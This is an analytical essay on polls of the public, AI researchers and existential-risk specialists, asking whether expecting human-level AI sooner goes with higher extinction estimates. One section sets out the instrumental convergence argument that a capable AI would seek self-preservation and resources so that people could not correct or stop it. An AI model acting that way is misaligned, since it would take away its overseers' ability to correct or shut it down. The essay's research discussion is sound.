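Asking people which issues matter most to them is a poor guide to how many think AI will cause human extinction. In Jain's mid-2026 poll for the magazine The Argument, 6% of voters named AI as a top issue, but far more thought it was likely to end humanity. In a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

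Because only 6% named AI as a top issue, the correlation between naming AI and expecting human-level AI soon can look weak even when the two are closely linked. If half the voters expected human-level AI soon, and everyone who named AI was in that half, phi would still be only 0.25. Timing can also affect how much priority people give the risk without affecting how likely they think it is, as seemed to happen with some of the people who rejected the CAIS statement.

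Visible effects of AI seem to influence people's priorities more than forecasts do. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that nobody has experienced. Underestimating exponential growth would also weaken the link between expecting human-level AI soon and thinking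 it could cause extinction, because someone who can't picture rapid progress may accept an early date without seeing what could follow from it. But the test measured how well messages mobilise people, so it doesn't show how likely people think extinction is.

### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

One reader of the AI Impacts results predicted that many unworried people would worry much more if they came to expect powerful AI soon. Researchers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups different forecasts of when AI will arrive and then asking each group about extinction. No published experiment appears to have done so.

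The closest experiment, described in UC Merced's article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is about jobs. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang, who had co-designed the 2018 GovAI survey, ran it in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. One group read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026. Two other groups read the same forecast with the year 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were about job losses.

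The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment, but that earlier dates did not generally raise it further. Only the group given 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group, perhaps because that date seemed more believable. The combined effect was modest and may have come from reading about job losses, whatever the date.

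With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference in worry of 0.16 standard deviations or more between groups given different dates, so a large effect is unlikely. However, the forecasts hardly changed people's expectations of when job losses would happen. The experiment shows that telling people about an early date has little effect, but it doesn't show what would happen if they believed it.

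An experiment on extinction could fail in the same way. Suppose a forecast brings people's expected date for human-level AI forward by two years, and each year earlier adds one percentage point to their extinction estimate. The forecast would raise the average estimate by two points. If estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 610 would be 2.8 points, so the experiment would probably fail to detect the effect. A good design would need a more persuasive forecast or a much larger sample. It would also need a conditional question, because when a question asks about extinction by a fixed date, earlier AI leaves more time for extinction to happen, which can raise estimates by itself.

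Hoes and Gilardi gave people alarming headlines about existential risk. They measured 19 outcomes, but not when people expected human-level AI, so their experiments don't show whether fear makes people expect it sooner.

### Whether the answers reveal beliefs

There is a good case that most people have no existing estimate of extinction risk for a survey to measure. A change of format moved the median by a factor of 600,000. One participant in the AI Impacts polls rated how compelling an argument for AI risk was at 4 out of 5, then cut their own estimate from 26% to 0%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate from 50% to 70%. Garry and colleagues cite decades of research on how shallow and changeable public opinion can be. On this view, people improvise answers from whatever the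 question suggests, so a correlation between two such answers reflects the questionnaire more than their opinions.

But the answers are more consistent than they would be if people were simply making them up on the spot. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for AI was 40% of its median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, even though the change of format greatly altered the estimates themselves. In Britain, the same four dangers (nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and objects from space) ranked above AI whether people wrote their own answers or chose from a list. In April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned people one of three wordings of its question about a pause in AI development, and support was between 57% and 61% for all three. At Harvard, people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more (a correlation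 of −0.38), as they should if they were learning something.

People can produce some of this order without firm beliefs. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 1% within 50 years to 5% within 100 and 20% within 500, but even people inventing numbers would know to give higher ones for longer periods. Poll totals can also stay the same while individuals change their answers. If 1,000 people tossed coins to decide whether to say AI was likely to end humanity, about half would say yes in every poll, and nobody's answer would predict their next one.

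Only repeated interviews with the same people would show how far individuals' answers reflect real views rather than guesses. Without them, a strong correlation between expecting human-level AI soon and thinking it could cause extinction would be more informative than a weak one. Independent guesses can't produce a strong correlation, so one that held up under reversed wording and different answer scales would be good evidence that people connect early AI with extinction. A correlation near zero could mean that people see no connection, or that their answers were too noisy to show one.

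## How the public compares with AI researchers and forecasters

There is little evidence that experts link early human-level AI with extinction, so a comparison with the public shouldn't assume that they do. The largest surveys of AI researchers, like public polls, report answers about timing and extinction separately. The only published correlation between the two seems to come from 59 people who work on existential risk, and it is weak.

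The term "experts" covers AI researchers, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and specialists in existential risk, many of whom chose that work because they were already worried. These groups have very different opinions, so the public could resemble one of them and not the others.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") by 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but according to its methods *FAQ*, those results are still to come.

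The 2023 answers are well suited to measuring the link between when researchers expect high-level machine intelligence and how good or bad they expect its effects to be. About 1,700 researchers gave usable forecasts of its arrival, and nearly everyone also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They assumed for the second question that the machines would exist, so their answers do not automatically depend on the arrival dates they expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* breaks the answers down by group instead of correlating them, but the anonymised data are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation.

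Any analysis of the correlation would need to account for how the date question was asked. Half the researchers gave the probability of arrival by fixed years, and the other half gave the years at which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put a 50% chance of arrival 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Combining the two groups' answers would weaken the correlation by adding variation that comes from the question format, not from what researchers believe.

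Among the published breakdowns, the one by region comes closest to showing a link between expecting human-level AI sooner and thinking extinction more likely. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median extinction estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. But when the question assumed that human-level AI would exist, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in every region. Researchers educated in Asia may therefore have been more confident that human-level AI would arrive, but no more likely to think it dangerous. These medians are imprecise because people probably favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small difference in opinion can either double a median or leave it unchanged.

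Another question gives a better idea of whether researchers think early AI is more dangerous. Researchers were asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. These answers show no consensus that faster progress is worse. If most researchers thought early arrival made disaster much more likely, more of them should have chosen a slower rate. However, some may think early AI is more dangerous but put more weight on its benefits.

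Researchers also doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to something far more capable. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance after thirty years. This doubt could weaken the link between their dates for human-level AI and their extinction estimates, as it could for the Americans who doubted a fast step to superhuman AI.

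### Specialists and forecasters

The only correlation here between when people expect advanced AI and how much risk they see comes from a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The 59 attendees surveyed gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The median year was 2033 and the median risk was 25%. Those who expected such AI sooner tended to see more risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between year and risk.

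With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to just above zero. Even if the measured correlation is accurate, differences in the dates people gave for human-level AI account for only 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The 2100 deadline can't explain much of the correlation, because everyone's date fell between 2027 and 2045, at least 55 years earlier. The narrow range of dates may have weakened the correlation, though, and a sample that included people who expected human-level AI in 2080 might show a stronger one.

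The dates attendees expected were more clearly related to their priorities. Those who expected AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Some of the lay people who rejected the CAIS statement similarly treated the danger as less urgent because it was distant.

No public poll has published a correlation to compare with the −0.25. If one found a correlation half as strong, the public might still connect the two judgments just as closely, because lay answers are probably less reliable, and unreliable answers weaken the measured correlation.

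The main source on forecasters' views is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors* gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general specialists in existential risk.

A later panel from the Forecasting Research Institute could supply better evidence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey wave in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive and about AI's overall impact on society. Because the panel repeats some questions, the institute could check whether people who move their arrival dates earlier become more pessimistic. The same analysis would work for all three groups,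 although "overall impact" is broader than extinction.

Some of the panel's questions would be unsuitable for comparison with public polls. *Introducing LEAP*, an early account of the panel, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts to guess what share of the panel would choose "very rapid progress" as the description of the world in 2030, and the institute corrected its report after critics objected. A guess about other people's future opinions is a poor substitute for a person's own estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

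### Dates and probabilities

Americans generally give earlier dates than researchers, and in some surveys they also give higher extinction estimates. A dash means there is no comparable figure:

| Group | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2018 | 2026 | – |
| American adults, June 2023 | – | 15% by 2100 |
| American college graduates | – | 2% by 2100 |
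| AI researchers, 2019 | 2060 | 2%, no deadline |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 5%, no deadline |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | – | 0.38% by 2100 |
| Existential risk summit, 2026 | 2033 | 25% by 2100 |

The definitions differ, and the figures for researchers and the summit include outcomes other than extinction. The closest match for dates is between GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans and the 2019 survey of researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Both asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks, and the public's date for a 50% chance of such machines was 34 years earlier than the researchers'. The question format can't explain this gap, because GovAI asked about fixed years, and researchers gave later dates when asked that way.

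Those two surveys are harder to compare on outcomes, because researchers gave each outcome a probability while the public chose the single outcome they expected. The median researcher put a 2% chance on an "extremely bad" result, and 12% of the public chose that result. If every researcher had put the chance at 2%, none would have chosen it. But researchers were clearly more optimistic overall. Their median probabilities added up to 47% for the two good outcomes and 12% for the two bad ones, whereas more of the public expected a bad outcome (34%) than a good one (27%).

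In the closest comparison on extinction itself, however, the college graduates who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question in percentages gave a median of 2%, between the answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts. Rethink Priorities' 15% came from adults in general, in a poll about a statement warning of extinction. Whether the public sees more risk than experts therefore depends on whom pollsters ask and how they ask.

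The gap in dates has probably narrowed because expert forecasts have moved earlier. For a decade, those forecasts showed no steady trend. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of around 2040–2050 for even odds of human-level AI, and the Expert Survey's date was 2060 in 2022. The Expert Survey's date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds the same shift across several forecasting methods. The Americans who guessed five years in 2023 are now much closer to expert opinion.

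### Higher on both, without a link

One group can give earlier dates for human-level AI and higher estimates of extinction risk than another, even if nobody in either group connects the two. Suppose 60% of the public expect human-level AI soon and 40% call extinction likely, while among researchers the shares are 20% and 10%. The correlation between the two answers (phi) could still be zero within each group.

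The public's answers could differ from researchers' for separate reasons on each question. A vague or undemanding idea of human-level AI leads people to expect it sooner, and some people may take "extinction" to include lesser disasters. People who have no idea may also choose something near the middle of the scale. An answer of 50% is far above the 10% chance that researchers gave to high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and the 5% they gave to extinction. Such guessing would produce averages like those in GovAI's survey, where Americans gave 54% for human-level AI by 2028 and 45% for harmful consequences of AI. Guessing raises both averages even if different people guess on each question, but it creates a correlation between the answers only if the same people guess on both, and that correlation doesn't reflect any reasoning.

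Swedes don't fit the American pattern. In the Umeå survey, 72% said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, yet 34% expected superintelligence beyond human control. The jobs question probably explains much of this, because it set a high bar and made people choose between "will" and "will not". People with only mild doubts about human-level AI had to rule it out, and could still see a serious risk. The published results don't show how many people expected both developments, so they aren't evidence against a link between individuals' answers to the two questions.

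### The reasons people give

Researchers and lay people raise some of the same objections. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, using statements based on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about". 35% agreed that people could always turn off AI that behaved badly. In Rethink Priorities' survey of the public, 22% of those who rejected the CAIS statement said AI was not yet a threat, and 9% said people would control it.

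Field's percentages are higher partly because respondents only had to agree with a statement, which is easier than thinking of the argument themselves. They also come from the whole sample, while Rethink Priorities sorted only the answers of people who disagreed. The comparison does show that some people with technical training still accept the argument from timing. But "worth worrying about" involves both timing and priority, as the public's answers did, and an expert could agree with the statement while thinking that AI will eventually be very dangerous.

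Field describes two clusters of beliefs about advanced AI among the experts. In one, AI is a controllable tool whose risks are overstated and which people can switch off. In the other, it is an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Experts who held the tool view also tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner. Field's "timelines" measure when experts *want* it, not when they expect it, so this correlation doesn't show whether experts who expect it sooner also give higher estimates of extinction risk.

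### A shared argument

If experts do connect the two judgments more closely than the public does, it may be because they know an argument that most lay people have never heard. According to this argument, a very capable AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain resources, because both would help it succeed. People might then be unable to correct or stop it. Specialists call this tendency for different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims "instrumental convergence".

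Several results suggest that the argument raises extinction estimates. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as this one. In the 2023 Expert Survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. The same survey presented a version of the argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that advanced AI gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

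Mentioning loss of control also raised researchers' estimates. AI Impacts asked a randomly chosen group of them how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment. The summary table in *Thousands of AI Authors* gives their median as 10%, compared with 5% among researchers asked about future AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so researchers made the same kind of error as the public did about nuclear weapons. They may have found extinction easier to believe once they were given a way it could happen.

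The difference between 9% and 5% may instead arise because people who are already worried think more about AI risk, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also reports a seemingly much larger difference: 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another of its tables gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, so that table and the 71% figure can't both be right.

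Most AI experts don't seem to know the argument well, either. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Researchers in the Expert Survey were asked which of eleven traits some leading AI systems would have in 2043, and they rated seeking power the least likely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

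Using AI is also different from knowing the arguments about its risks. *Thousands of AI Authors* compares researchers with voters in a 2023 poll by Harvard CAPS and Harris. Voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who hadn't. Researchers have far more experience with AI than either group, but they were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

The argument gives people who expect very capable AI the same reason to fear extinction whether they expect it in 2030 or in 2090. To conclude that early AI is more dangerous, they need a further belief, for example that researchers will learn to control AI if they have enough time. Among people who know the argument, fear of extinction should therefore depend more on whether they expect such AI at all than on when they expect it.

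### Community and selection

Experts' answers about timing and risk could also be correlated because of who the experts are. People who fear AI are more likely to join the AI safety community, where they hear from colleagues that human-level AI is close and dangerous. They may adopt both views without deriving one from the other.

Who attends an event affects how much risk the group reports. At the Harvard event, the audience answered a question adapted from the Expert Survey before the talk began. Their median answer was 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to the audience having chosen to come, though the wording and answer options also differed and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The summit attendees, whom the organisers had picked for their work on existential risk, gave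 earlier dates and higher risks than researchers in general.

Field's survey shows how much a few members of this community can affect a correlation. Safety researchers disagreed far more than other experts with the statements that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about (an average of 1.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.18 among academics) and that catastrophic risks were overstated (1.57 compared with 3.27). All their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Even if answers to the two statements were unrelated within each profession, the differences between professions would produce a correlation of about 0.1 across the sample, nearly all of it due to those seven people. Most of them came through Field's own Cambridge fellowship.

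Critics have raised similar doubts about the Expert Survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed the extinction question, and describes critics' concerns about effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so worried people could have been over-represented. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the results, one commenter estimated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, the share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction would fall from about 40% to 20%, but thought so large an effect implausible.

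AI Impacts has a good reply to the objection that its survey overstates researchers' overall concern because worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median risk of 5%. Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates and higher risks but were less likely than average to take part, so correcting for that would make researchers look slightly more worried.

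That reply doesn't settle whether a small group could create a link between expecting human-level AI soon and calling extinction likely. In the Expert Survey, 10% of researchers said they had given the social impacts of such machines "a great deal" of thought. Suppose 90% of this group expected human-level AI soon and 90% called extinction likely, compared with 30% and 20% of everyone else. Even if the two answers were unrelated within each group, the correlation (phi) across the whole sample would be 0.18. Removing the small group would eliminate the correlation but barely change the median extinction estimate.

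Selection therefore explains much of why some expert groups report more risk than others, but nobody has shown how much it contributes to a link between individuals' answers. A researcher could start by using the Expert Survey's public data to calculate the correlation separately for people who had thought a little, a moderate amount and a lot about the subject. If the correlation held among those who had thought little, it would be hard to attribute to the AI safety community.

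If the link appeared only among those who had thought a lot, either explanation could be right, and it would take an experiment to tell which. Field's design is a good starting point. Field randomly assigned experts to read one of four texts, including a summary by Russell of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals and a magazine article that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk. Asking participants for an arrival estimate and a conditional extinction estimate after the reading would show whether the argument itself strengthens the link. The same test would work on members of the public who had never encountered the argument.
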